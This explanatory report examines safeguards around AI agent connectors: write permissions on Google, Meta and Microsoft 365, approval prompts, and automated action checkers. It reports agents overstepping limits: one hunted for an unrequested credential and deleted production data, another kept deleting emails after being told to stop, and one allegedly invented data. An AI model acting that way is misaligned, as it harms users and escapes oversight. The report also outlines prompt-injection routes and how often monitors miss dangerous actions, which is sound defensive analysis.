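Crane mainly blames the companies around the model. PocketOS had used the strongest model on the market and given it explicit safety rules, but the agent still deleted the data. Crane concludes that rules in a prompt are only advice, and that platforms must enforce limits in their tokens and delete functions. The rule the agent quoted afterward prohibited destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track changes to code, so it did not cover a request to a cloud host's API. People who write such rules have to foresee each dangerous action, whereas a token without delete permission blocks any deletion attempted with it.

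An earlier deletion supports this view. A customer, antjanlaban, meant to delete one volume but deleted another, and the same missing safeguard made the mistake permanent. Some readers of Crane's story blamed PocketOS instead. One person replying in sungkhum's thread said there was no danger as long as users didn't keep a production key in "a random file". But Crane didn't know that the key could delete production data, and Railway has accepted that its process gave too little indication of this.

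The model arguably shares the blame. Antjanlaban had at least set out to delete a volume, whereas the PocketOS agent was working on a staging task. When it hit an obstacle, the obvious next step was to ask Crane for the right credential. Instead, it searched unrelated files for a key and used it for something nobody had requested. Broad permissions made that possible, but they don't explain why the agent looked for a key. Abdelwahab makes a similar point on Railway's behalf, saying that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to continue.

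It is harder to settle whether this was misalignment or incompetence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think that misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences may explain the database deletions in their collection better than a hidden goal would. If the PocketOS agent's explanation is accurate, it guessed that it was deleting only test data, which fits that reading. Lemkin's allegation that the SaaStr agent invented data fits it less well.

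When setting up a connector, the permissions deserve attention first, because their effect doesn't depend on the answer. As with wrong tool choices on GitHub, a more careful model would make fewer such deletions, but if the token can't delete volumes, the model can't use it to make them at all.

Improving the model has the advantage of reducing risk across platforms. Railway's 48-hour window protects only data on Railway, and Replit's separate databases protect only apps on Replit. An agent that searches for credentials when it meets an obstacle will do so on every computer where it runs, and may find a key to a platform that still deletes data immediately.

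## Advertising connectors from Google and Meta

Money that an agent mistakenly spends on ads is harder to recover than a deleted database that the platform has backed up. By November 2026, Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X all had official MCP servers for their advertising platforms, according to *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026). Google's server started as read-only and stayed that way for almost 13 months, while Meta's could create and edit campaigns from the day it launched.

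### Google's server can now write, but not to budgets

Google said in July 2025 that it was exploring an MCP server for Google Ads, and it released one on 7 October (PPC Land, 2025). (Adspirer, which sells an alternative, wrongly dates the release to early 2026.) The server had two tools. `list_accessible_customers` shows which advertising accounts the user can reach, and `search` queries data such as spending and clicks.

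Google later added `get_resource_metadata`, which describes the fields a query can use. Google probably added it between April and September 2026, because Digital Applied's *Google Ads MCP Server Setup for Claude and Gemini* (2026), a guide from 18 April, lists two tools, and a September article in Search Engine Journal lists three.

The server stopped being read-only on 2 November 2026. Version 0.0.6 added four write tools, as Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets*, reports:

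- `create_asset` makes the text, images, links and other pieces that ads use.
- `upload_video_asset` uploads a video to YouTube, unlisted by default.
- `manage_labels` creates, updates and removes the labels that advertisers use to organise an account.
- `manage_label_associations` attaches labels to campaigns, keywords and other items, or removes them.

None of these tools can change a campaign, budget, bid or keyword, so an agent can't use them to overspend directly. But a label can still affect spending if other software acts on it. For example, if an advertiser's script raises bids on everything labelled "bestseller" and an agent puts that label on the wrong campaign, the script will raise that campaign's bids.

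For each write, the agent first makes a dry run, a trial call that changes nothing, and then confirms the change with a checksum, a short code calculated from data. This should stop an agent from proposing one change and making another. It offers less protection against an agent that proposes the wrong change, because the agent can presumably make both calls itself unless the host asks the user for approval between them.

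Google turned the write tools on by default and made no announcement. Its developer guide, last updated three days before the release, still described the server as read-only. Rijo points out that agencies and companies had approved the server on that basis. The installation command in Google's guide fetches the current code from GitHub rather than a fixed version, so a user could receive the write tools without deciding to upgrade.

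The guide also names only one scope, `adwords`, and no read-only alternative. The server was therefore read-only before because it lacked write tools, and users apparently didn't have to grant a new permission for those tools to work. Anyone who still wants a read-only server has to turn them off in a configuration file.

### Meta's tools at launch and now

Meta released its server as an open beta on 29 April 2026, initially for Claude and ChatGPT. mcp.directory's *Meta Ads MCP and CLI* reports 29 tools at launch: ten for product catalogues, seven for performance insights, five for campaigns, four for datasets and three for accounts. These categories don't separate tools that read data from tools that write it. The five campaign tools were probably the five that Meta now lists for creating, editing and activating campaigns, all of which write data.

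The current documentation lists many more tools. The table below shows the number of tools in Meta's *Ad creation and management*, updated in July, and *Catalog creation and management*, updated in October. An ad set is a group of ads with a shared audience and budget, and a custom audience is a list of people to target.

| Group | Read tools | Write tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and pages | 5 | 0 | 5 |
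| Campaigns, ad sets and ads | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Images, videos and other ad content | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Searching ads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Instagram posts | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Custom audiences | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Product catalogues | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| Total | 32 | 27 | 59 |

The total is higher because Meta's *Ads MCP Server* lists five more categories, including one for creating and managing experiments. Meta has redrawn most of its categories since launch, so their growth is hard to measure, but the number of catalogue tools grew from 10 to 31.

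Five of the 27 write tools delete something, and the one that deletes product feeds can remove more than a user might expect. A product feed imports goods to advertise into a catalogue. If an agent deletes a feed to stop the import, Meta also removes the products that came from it, unless another source supplies them.

The read tool `ads_library_search` also exposes an agent to text from strangers, because it searches Meta's public ad library, where a competitor could plant instructions in an ad. An agent that uses this tool can have all three properties in Meta's own Rule of Two: it processes untrusted input, has access to private data and can make changes.

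In its general advice on MCP servers, Meta tells users not to give write permission to agents that process untrusted input. This advice is hard to follow with the ads server. For developers who supply their own access token, Meta's *Get started* lists seven permissions to grant together, including `ads_read` and `ads_management`. Elevarus' *The Meta Ads MCP for Claude*, a marketing agency's guide from May, warns that a session described as read-only can still write if the token includes `ads_management`.

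### What a paused campaign prevents

Meta's main safeguard is to create new campaigns, ad sets and ads in a paused state. They can't spend money until someone activates them, which requires a separate tool, `ads_activate_entity`. According to Meta's documentation, the host asks for confirmation before activation.

Suppose an advertiser asks an agent for a campaign with a budget of $50 a day. Meta's command-line tool for ads takes amounts in hundredths of the currency unit, so the correct value is 5000, as in the example in *Introducing Ads CLI* (Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues, 2026). If the agent converts the amount twice, it enters 500000 and sets a budget of $5,000 a day.

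If the campaign started immediately and nobody checked it for three days, it could spend $15,000 instead of $150. If the campaign were created paused, the advertiser could correct the budget before spending anything.

An agent that works on several platforms could plausibly make this kind of mistake. Google's advertising interface counts money in millionths, so $50 is 50,000,000. If the agent entered that figure in Meta's tool, which counts in cents, it would request a budget of $500,000 a day.

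The pause only gives a person time to notice the mistake. If the host's prompt shows the campaign's name but not its budget, the advertiser may approve $5,000 a day believing it is $50. The prompt would be more useful if it showed the daily amount, currency and end date. If the advertiser has given the activation tool standing approval, the host may not show a prompt at all.

Meta's command-line tool, released on the same day as the server, also creates campaigns in a paused state, but it is designed to run unattended. Two of its options, `--no-input` and `--force`, suppress every prompt. An agent can therefore create a campaign, an ad set and an ad, then activate them with three more commands before anyone looks at the budget.

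X chose the same default for its advertising server in August 2026. *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ten of the server's 23 tools have write access, and that every campaign an agent creates stays paused until a person activates it.

### Edits to a live campaign

Meta's documentation doesn't describe the same protection for edits. The tool `ads_update_entity` changes fields on an existing campaign, ad set or ad, and its description mentions neither a pause nor a confirmation. If a campaign is already running with the correct $50 budget and the advertiser asks to increase it to $60, an agent that makes the same conversion error would raise the live campaign's budget to $6,000.

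Meta's ad review wouldn't catch this either. According to Meta's *Best Practices* for its advertising interface, new images, text or targeting send an ad back for review, but changes to the budget, bid or schedule do not.

AdKit's *How to Set Up the Meta Ads MCP in 3 Steps* warned in May that agents could edit live budgets with no undo, draft mode or confirmation screen. AdKit sells a competing product. Its warning is too broad because new campaigns start paused, but it fits what Meta documented for live campaigns. A host application may still show a confirmation prompt before any write.

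Even if the advertiser quickly corrects a wrong edit, the campaign may perform worse for a while. Meta's system goes through a learning phase after a large change to an ad set's budget, bidding, audience or content. This phase typically lasts until the ad set gets 50 of the results it aims for, such as purchases. PPC Land (2026) notes that an agent making frequent edits could restart the phase repeatedly. When the connector launched, a Meta employee advised users to remind their agents about the learning phase, but an agent may not follow a reminder in a prompt.

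A pause also does not protect against other changes to things already in use. If an agent enters the wrong price for a product in a live catalogue, ads may show that price to customers. If it removes people from a custom audience, ad sets that target the audience may stop reaching them.

Meta has since added a control that covers live campaigns. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) describes rules that set which actions an agent may take on a particular ad account or catalogue. An advertiser can let the agent read performance data but block changes to budgets, campaigns or ad content, or require approval for them. On 22 September, Meta updated the post to announce that developers can set these rules on many accounts at once.

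These rules protect better than a host's approval prompt, because a user can't remove them by clicking "always allow" in a chat. But someone has to set them, and Meta doesn't yet offer them on every account. They also apply only to the MCP server, so an agent that finds the access token might bypass them by contacting Meta's advertising interface directly.

A limit on the size of each change would suit this mistake better than a rule against all budget changes, which would also block useful ones. With a maximum increase of 20%, the agent could raise the budget from $50 to $60 but not to $6,000.

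### Opening the server to other apps

On 16 July 2026, Meta opened the ads server to any developer with a Meta app. Until then, only Meta's own connectors had offered this access (PPC Land, 2026). Agencies and others that manage businesses' data for them must first submit their app for review.

The change made confirmation before activation less certain, because Meta relies on the host to ask for it and many more companies can now build hosts. Levitan and Patel suggest that developers apply rules as soon as a customer connects, starting with read-only access or required approval and allowing more as trust grows. These rules protect customers even if the app's own prompts are poor.

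Meta was more cautious with a separate server for developers who build on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. *Announcing Meta Social Technologies MCP* (Lieberman, 2026) introduced it on 30 June as a way to look up documentation, check an app's status and investigate errors. It was called Developer Tools MCP until August. PPC Land counted ten tools at launch, only one of which could make changes. That tool managed webhook subscriptions, which determine the automatic messages Meta sends to a developer's software. Users can give an agent either a Read or a Manage scope for each app, but the permissions listed for the ads server do not separate the two.

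Meta also added six tools to this server on 26 October, including four write tools, according to *Meta's developer MCP gains six tools that let AI agents create apps* (Rijo, 2026). The write tools create an app, create a business account to own it, link the two, and add a use case such as WhatsApp messaging. Each requires confirmation, and Meta limits app creation to 15 calls a day.

A new app starts in development mode with no use cases, which limits the harm from creating an app by accident, much as pausing does for a campaign. Adding a use case is riskier because it gives the app new privileges and the server can't remove the use case afterwards.

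Google released its four write tools exactly a week after Meta's new tools. Meta announced its tools in a blog post and released them gradually, while Google enabled its own in every default installation without telling users.

### Unofficial connectors that write to Google Ads

While Google's server stayed read-only, other developers offered write functions. One unofficial server, first released on 24 January 2026 according to PyPI (2026), can create campaigns, enable them and change bids. According to PyPI's *Google Ads MCP Server*, the server creates campaigns paused and offers a dry run but does not require one.

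Another server, *google-ads-write-mcp* by YerayRodri, has 26 tools, including one that changes a campaign's daily budget. Its developer recommends using Google's server to read and this one to write. An agent with both servers has full control of the advertising account, even though Google's server can't change a budget.

Users can struggle to tell whose software they are installing. The install command in the January server's instructions uses the name `google-ads-mcp`, but the server is listed as `google-ads-mcp-rw`, so anyone who copies the command requests a different package. In the online directory Glama, the entry *Google Ads MCP Server* has an "Official" label above a notice that Google doesn't officially support the software and that it is mainly for experiments.

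Larger companies sell write access too. Windsor.ai announced in June 2026 that agents could pause, enable and create Google campaigns and change budgets and bid strategies (*Windsor.ai Expands Cross-Channel Ad Campaign Execution Capabilities to Claude, ChatGPT, and Copilot*). Search Engine Journal's *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads* argued in September that the industry would get write access from other companies before getting it from Google. Its author owns Optmyzr, which sells a connector with write access.

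There is little evidence of how many people use these products to make changes. Windsor.ai claims more than 13,000 clients across its whole business, which has over 350 data connectors, but it doesn't say how many clients let an agent edit ads.

Google's caution can explain only part of the demand for third-party connectors with write access. Windsor.ai also writes to Meta's platform, where the official server has always had write tools. So does Pipeboard's *Meta Ads MCP*, which belongs to a family of advertising connectors with more than 230 tools. Many customers probably want one connector for all their advertising accounts and would pay for it even if every platform offered full access. But the products marketed as adding write access to Google's server exist because Google left that gap. The November release didn't close it, and an advertiser who wants an agent to change a Google budget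 must still use third-party software.

Unofficial servers that can change budgets weaken the case for Google staying read-only, but don't defeat it. An advertiser has to find an unofficial server and decide to trust it, so fewer people are likely to expose their budgets than if Google had turned on budget tools for everyone. Those who use one rely on safeguards that Google hasn't designed or checked.

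### Overspending and suspended accounts

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an agent overspending through either company's official server. Google's server has never been able to raise a budget, so only Meta's record, which begins in April 2026, is much use for judging the risk. Cases may also go unreported, since advertisers have little reason to publicise a loss of a few hundred dollars and agencies have good reason to keep quiet about losing a client's money.

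Reports of suspended accounts are more common. When Meta announced its connectors, one advertiser replied that they would be worthless unless the company addressed bans for using automation. According to *Meta Ads MCP ban* by Porter Metrics, which sells marketing software, Meta has since stated in its help centre that connecting through its server is safe and unlikely on its own to get an account banned. Porter Metrics points out that this assurance doesn't cover everything an agent might do after connecting. The suspension notices it quotes give automation that breaks Meta's rules as the reason, but don't name a particular connector.

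*Will connecting AI tools to Meta ads get you banned in 2026?*, from another vendor, GoMarble, finds the same pattern in every reported suspension. An agent created ads, moved budgets or updated audiences in a loop without a person approving the changes, and Meta suspended the account after a few days. GoMarble attributes the suspensions to checks that Meta built years ago to catch bots. These checks react to rapid or malformed requests, regardless of what the user intended.

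Neither company gives the number of suspensions, and both sell products to advertisers worried about them. GoMarble's cases also include agents that used Meta's advertising interface directly, so the cases don't show that the official server is riskier than other software. If GoMarble's explanation is right, an advertiser could lose access to an account even if they wanted every change the agent made.

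## How Claude's Microsoft 365 connector moved from reading to writing

Anthropic introduced write tools more cautiously than Google did. Its Microsoft 365 connector links Claude to Outlook email and calendars, Teams chat, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. For companies that already used the connector, it stayed read-only until an administrator allowed writing. On or after 9 December 2026, Anthropic plans to turn on any write tools that these companies' administrators have not reviewed, with the user's approval required before each use.

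| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2025 | Launch, with search and analysis |
| April 2026 | Every Claude plan gets the connector, including the free one |
| 7 July 2026 | Write tools for email, calendars, mailbox settings and files |
| September 2026 | Write tools for Teams messages |
| 9 November 2026 | Administrators can let users stop confirming each email, Teams message or calendar change |
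| 9 December 2026 or later (planned) | Unreviewed write tools change from "Blocked" to "Needs approval" |

Anthropic's *Claude and your productivity platforms* (2025) gives the launch date, and McCann (2026) reports the April expansion in *Anthropic Expands Claude Microsoft 365 Integration for All User Plans*. Anthropic's *Release notes* list the July tools but neither the November change nor Teams messaging, which Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365* dates to September. An administrator who relied only on the release notes would have missed both, although some administrators see a notice about the November change in their settings.

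### Who has to agree

Before anyone in a company can connect, an owner of its Claude account must add the connector, according to Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*. An administrator of Microsoft Entra, the service that manages the company's Microsoft accounts, must then consent on behalf of all staff. For write access, the Entra administrator must also approve a longer list of permissions, and someone must choose a setting for each write tool.

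The consent covers two apps (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude*, 2026). The client app may only call the server app, which holds the permissions for Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365 data. When a user signs in, Anthropic's server exchanges the sign-in token for a second one that works on Graph. According to Anthropic, neither the user nor their Claude client can access the second token, so an agent can't find it in a file, as the PocketOS agent found Railway's. Every call also runs with the user's own rights.

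A company can start with a pilot group by admitting only certain users to both apps, but everyone else then loses the connector entirely, including for reading. To let everyone read while, say, 20 people try out writing, the company needs custom roles, which Anthropic offers on Enterprise plans and extended to individual connector tools in May 2026.

As a security measure, many companies accept sign-ins only from their own network. The connector's requests come from Anthropic's servers, so such a policy blocks it for everyone. Anthropic recommends exempting the servers' addresses from the policy, and the exemption covers everything the connector does, including writes.

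### Thirty-five write tools under eight scopes

Anthropic's current security guide lists 42 tools, of which 7 read and 35 write. Four of the write tools are for Teams, and the other 31 are for the areas that Anthropic opened in July.

| Scope | Write tools | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| `Mail.ReadWrite` | 11 | Draft email, move messages to Deleted Items, restore conversations, apply categories |
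| `Files.ReadWrite.All` | 7 | Create, replace, rename, move, copy and delete files and folders |
| `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` | 6 | Manage the list of categories, create and delete inbox rules, set automatic replies |
| `Calendars.ReadWrite` | 4 | Create, change, delete and respond to events |
| `Mail.Send` | 3 | Send and forward email, send drafts |
| `ChannelMessage.Send` | 2 | Post and reply in Teams channels |
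| `ChatMessage.Send` | 1 | Send a message in an existing Teams chat |
| `Chat.Create` | 1 | Start a Teams chat |

Suppose a company wants Claude to draft replies that staff then check and send themselves. The administrator can withhold the `Mail.Send` scope, and Microsoft will refuse any attempt to send. But drafting requires `Mail.ReadWrite`, which also lets the agent move a batch of messages to Deleted Items, and Entra can't grant one ability without the other. The administrator has to grant the scope and then block the deletion tools in Claude's settings, so only Anthropic's software prevents a deletion that Microsoft would accept.

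`MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` is just as broad. The agent needs this scope to change a category's colour, but it also lets the agent create a rule that acts on every future email.

The read permissions are broad too. SharePoint search covers every site the user can open, and Anthropic doesn't support Microsoft's permissions for selected sites, so a user can't limit the connector to one project's files the way a fine-grained GitHub token limits an agent to one repository. A beta feature lets enterprise customers block files and emails with certain sensitivity labels, but it doesn't protect unlabelled material.

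### Granting write scopes by accident

An Entra administrator can grant all eight write scopes while trying to repair a read tool. Some Teams tools need a permission that lets them list the user's teams. Anthropic added this permission after many companies had consented, and without it the tools fail with a "Missing scope" error. Anthropic's fix is for the administrator to consent again, which grants the connector's full current set of permissions. This includes any write permissions the administrator had revoked, so Anthropic advises revoking them again.

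Nothing changes at first, because the write tools are still blocked in Claude's settings. A write needs both the scope and the tool, so the December change's effect on each company will depend on which scopes it has consented to.

| Entra consent | Write tools still blocked by default | After the December change |
|---|---|---|
| Read scopes only | No writes | The tools switch on, but Microsoft should refuse the calls |
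| Read and write scopes | No writes | Writes work once the user approves them |

The second row applies to an administrator who repaired a Teams tool in October and forgot about it. A company that wants to stay read-only can set the tools to "Blocked", and Anthropic says it will keep that setting in December. Revoking the write scopes as well would be safer.

### What "Always allow" means

Administrators can set each write tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". "Always allow" is easy to misread because its effect depends on where Claude is working. In an ordinary chat, it lets each user turn off confirmations, but Claude keeps asking until the user does so. In a mode called "Automatically approve", and in some scheduled tasks, it lets Claude use the tool without asking anyone.

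Users on Team and Enterprise plans could not turn off confirmations for some tools. In late October, Anthropic's *Microsoft 365 connector security guide* listed eight such tools: three that send email, two that create or change calendar events, and three that post in Teams. By 19 November, the list had grown to 11, with new tools for deleting events, responding to invitations and setting automatic replies, and Anthropic had announced that this restriction would end entirely.

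The limit doesn't apply to companies that first add the connector after 9 November. In companies that added it earlier, an administrator can lift the limit for a tool by choosing "Always allow", and Anthropic will remove it for everyone on or after 9 December. Any of the 11 tools that an administrator hasn't set by then will switch to "Needs approval". These changes don't apply to organisations that have turned on Claude's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

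"Needs approval" is a reasonable default for a new write tool. But the plan is less cautious when administrators do nothing, because their company still moves from no writing to writing with approval prompts. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the tools would stay blocked until an administrator enabled them. The late-October guide didn't mention the change, so companies that relied on it had less than six weeks' notice.

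Anthropic's setup page gives conflicting accounts of what happens when an administrator chooses "Always allow" before December. One passage says the limit ends immediately, while another says users must still confirm each use until Anthropic removes the limit. The security guide agrees with the first, so it is safer to expect the limit to end immediately. A user's earlier choice of "Always allow" for a tool may also take effect immediately, without the user being asked again.

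These stages don't apply to people with a personal Microsoft account. Between late October and 19 November, Anthropic opened the connector to personal accounts, such as Outlook.com accounts, on its individual plans. These users get 28 of the 35 write tools as soon as they connect, because no administrator controls their access. They don't get Teams messaging, inbox rules or automatic replies. By default, Claude asks them before it sends, changes, moves or deletes anything, unless they are using a mode that skips the question.

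### Write tools outside the limit

Other people usually see the results of the 11 tools. For example, a colleague receives an email, or a meeting disappears from a client's calendar. The other 24 mostly change the user's own mailbox and files, and users can choose "Always allow" for them if their administrator permits it.

A less visible action can do more harm than a more visible one. If Claude wrongly accepts a meeting invitation, the user can decline it afterwards, but an inbox rule keeps acting on new mail until someone notices it. Outlook's rules can delete messages or forward them to another address, and Anthropic's table lists the tool only as "Create an inbox rule". If the tool supports forwarding, an agent that obeys a planted instruction could make a single call that keeps sending the user's new mail to an attacker.

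Replacing a file's content is also outside the limit. SharePoint can keep earlier versions, but the company's settings determine how many, and people may work from the wrong figures before anyone checks. Copying a file can leak data too. If an agent copies a salary list into a folder that the company shares with a supplier, the supplier can read it, even though the agent never used a tool that sends anything.

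### Limits, recycle bins and labels

Anthropic lists several other safeguards, which protect against some accidents better than others.

- **Rate limits.** Each user has a maximum number of writes, sends and recipients. The guide gives no figures, so a company can't tell whether a runaway agent would stop after 20 emails or 2,000.
- **No attachments.** Claude can't send, forward or draft a message with a file attached. It can still copy the text of a document into the body of an email.
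- **Recoverable deletion.** Files go to the recycle bin and messages to Deleted Items, and one tool restores deleted conversations. This is the most dependable of the four, because it works even if nobody was watching when the agent made the mistake. It does nothing for a sent email or for the notice that Microsoft 365 automatically sends when Claude changes a meeting.
- **Attribution.** Emails that Claude sends carry a header, a line of technical data, that identifies them as sent by an agent.

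Mail programs normally hide such headers, so the label is more useful to an investigator or a mail filter than to the person reading the message. Teams messages, calendar changes and file edits have no label, and a Teams message from Claude appears to colleagues under the user's name. The company's Microsoft 365 audit log records the time, user, operation, and file or message, and Anthropic separately logs tool calls, so someone who knows to look can probably reconstruct what happened.

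### How carefully people approve

The confirmation prompt is the main safeguard for sends and calendar changes, so much of the protection depends on whether people read it. The host enforces the prompt, rather than relying on the agent to follow an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who only told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

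The largest body of evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless and correct to approve, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

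An experiment in the same post provides stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and the testers were not told what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

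The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer on a live product and may have paid less attention. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace the prompts. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Yan's experiment is closer to what a Microsoft 365 user does. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions involving email, files, payments and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

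The people with standing rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with roughly 54% for the model and 60% for the people who approved each action. (These shares follow from Yan's counts and the reported differences between groups.) Most people with standing rules had chosen "ask" for nearly everything, so they still had to make decisions one by one. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

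People caught around 60% of the bad actions in one experiment and 14% in the other. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. Yan's participants saw 18 plainly described actions and had practised on examples first, while Anthropic's testers saw many technical commands in the middle of other work. People may therefore pay more attention when asked to approve an email than a shell command, at least for the first few requests of the day. Neither experiment tested the Microsoft 365 connector.

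Many people stop seeing prompts because they turn on automatic approval. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports a separate Anthropic study in which new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, offers another explanation, that repeated approval may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver.

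*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. It found that in 80 of them, the user had switched to automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do. An Outlook prompt that shows an email's full text and recipients is much easier to judge than one that shows only the tool's name.

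### Automated checks in place of prompts

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in the HIPAA configuration (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). Anthropic had announced in October that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The connector's "Automatically approve" mode appears to be the same feature.

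In Claude Code, it works like this:

1. A filter scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection.
2. Tools that can't change anything run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder.
3. For other actions, including calls through connectors, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If it decides to block, the model looks again and reasons about the case before giving a final answer.
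5. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring the user back in.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not what the agent has read or written in between. This keeps planted text and the agent's own arguments from influencing the check. But it also means the check can't trace where a detail came from. If a user types "send Dana the forecast", the checking model receives an email with an address and some numbers. The check can't establish whether the address came from the company directory or from an attacker's message.

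OpenAI released a similar check for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions at the edge of the sandbox. The table below gives OpenAI's error rates as repeated in *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026).

| Check | What it faced | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
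| Claude Code, early version | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 17% |
| Claude Code, early version | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August | Attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% (12% before changes) |
| Codex | Actions that went beyond the request | 9.7% |
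| Codex | Prompt injections | 0.7% |

The rows come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the two products. The 17% figure is the most relevant to an honest agent that does too much, and Anthropic treats it as the most important. It is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, as if a request to "clean up the PR" also authorised overwriting the project's history.

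The same mistake could happen in a mailbox, where "Deal with the invitations for next week" could mean listing them or declining them all.

The two steps together wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The first quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5%, so the second look prevents most of the interruptions. But the second look also lets more danger through, since the quick decision alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions.

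In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injection attacks on Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models without any check. The models themselves therefore provided nearly all the protection, and the test shows little about how much auto mode's check adds.

All of these figures are for coding. Anthropic has published no comparable error rates for sending email or changing calendars, and it warns Microsoft 365 users that the check can miss risky actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that Codex's check looks only at actions for which the agent asks to cross a boundary, so a foolish action within the agent's existing access never triggers a review.

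### The case for fewer prompts

Prompts about harmless actions use up a user's limited attention. If the testers' decline from 17% to 5% is typical, a user who has confirmed 50 calendar changes is a weak safeguard against the next one. Removing most of those 50 prompts could make the remaining ones more effective.

People also respond to too many permission prompts by turning them all off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode with no permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. These users would otherwise have no check, so even an automated one that misses 11% or 17% of dangerous actions adds protection.

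Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that auto mode is safer, because a model graded the sessions and users chose their own mode. Those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

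The argument is weakest for users who read each prompt and for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. For many companies, an email to the wrong client is just as serious. Under the new settings, a company can keep "Needs approval" for the three tools that send email and relax it for categories and drafts, which would leave few enough prompts for users to read each one.

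Claude Code's users do reject requests that merit consideration. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than safety. Still, a user who sees one list of 12 proposed emails, with recipients, is more likely to spot a wrong name than one who clicks through 12 separate prompts.

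## How ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot handle tools added after approval

Anthropic built its own Microsoft 365 connector, so it could hold back the write tools until it had settings for them. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot also connect to servers that other companies run, and those companies can add or change tools at any time. Someone must then decide whether an approval given in April also covers a delete tool added in October. OpenAI leaves this decision mainly to a company's administrator, while Microsoft leaves much of it to the user.

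Suppose a company has approved a notes connector with the tools `search_pages`, `get_page` and `update_page`. The connector's publisher then adds `delete_page`.

### ChatGPT's three choices for later actions

OpenAI calls a connector an "app" and a tool an "action". Where an app supports it, an administrator can turn individual read and write actions on or off. A separate setting covers actions that the publisher adds later, as OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains. It has three options:

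- "Enable all new actions" makes `delete_page` available without any further decision by the administrator.
- "Only enable new read actions" keeps `delete_page` off, but would let in a new `export_page` tool if it counted as reading.
- "Disable new actions" keeps both off until the administrator enables them.

The third option applies only to actions added later, so an administrator who chooses it in December doesn't turn off a delete action that ChatGPT enabled in November. Some apps don't have these controls, so the administrator can only accept or refuse the whole app.

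The second option suits many companies, but it depends on correct labels. If the label comes from the server's own `readOnlyHint`, a write tool could get through because a careless publisher marked it as read-only. Even a correctly labelled read tool can create a new way for data to leak.

Once an action is on, a second group of settings determines when ChatGPT asks before using it. The options are to ask every time, allow reading, allow low-risk actions or, for some apps, allow everything. If an app is set to both "Enable all new actions" and "Allow all actions", ChatGPT could run `delete_page` without asking, before anyone at the company knew the tool existed, although OpenAI's own safety checks might still block the call.

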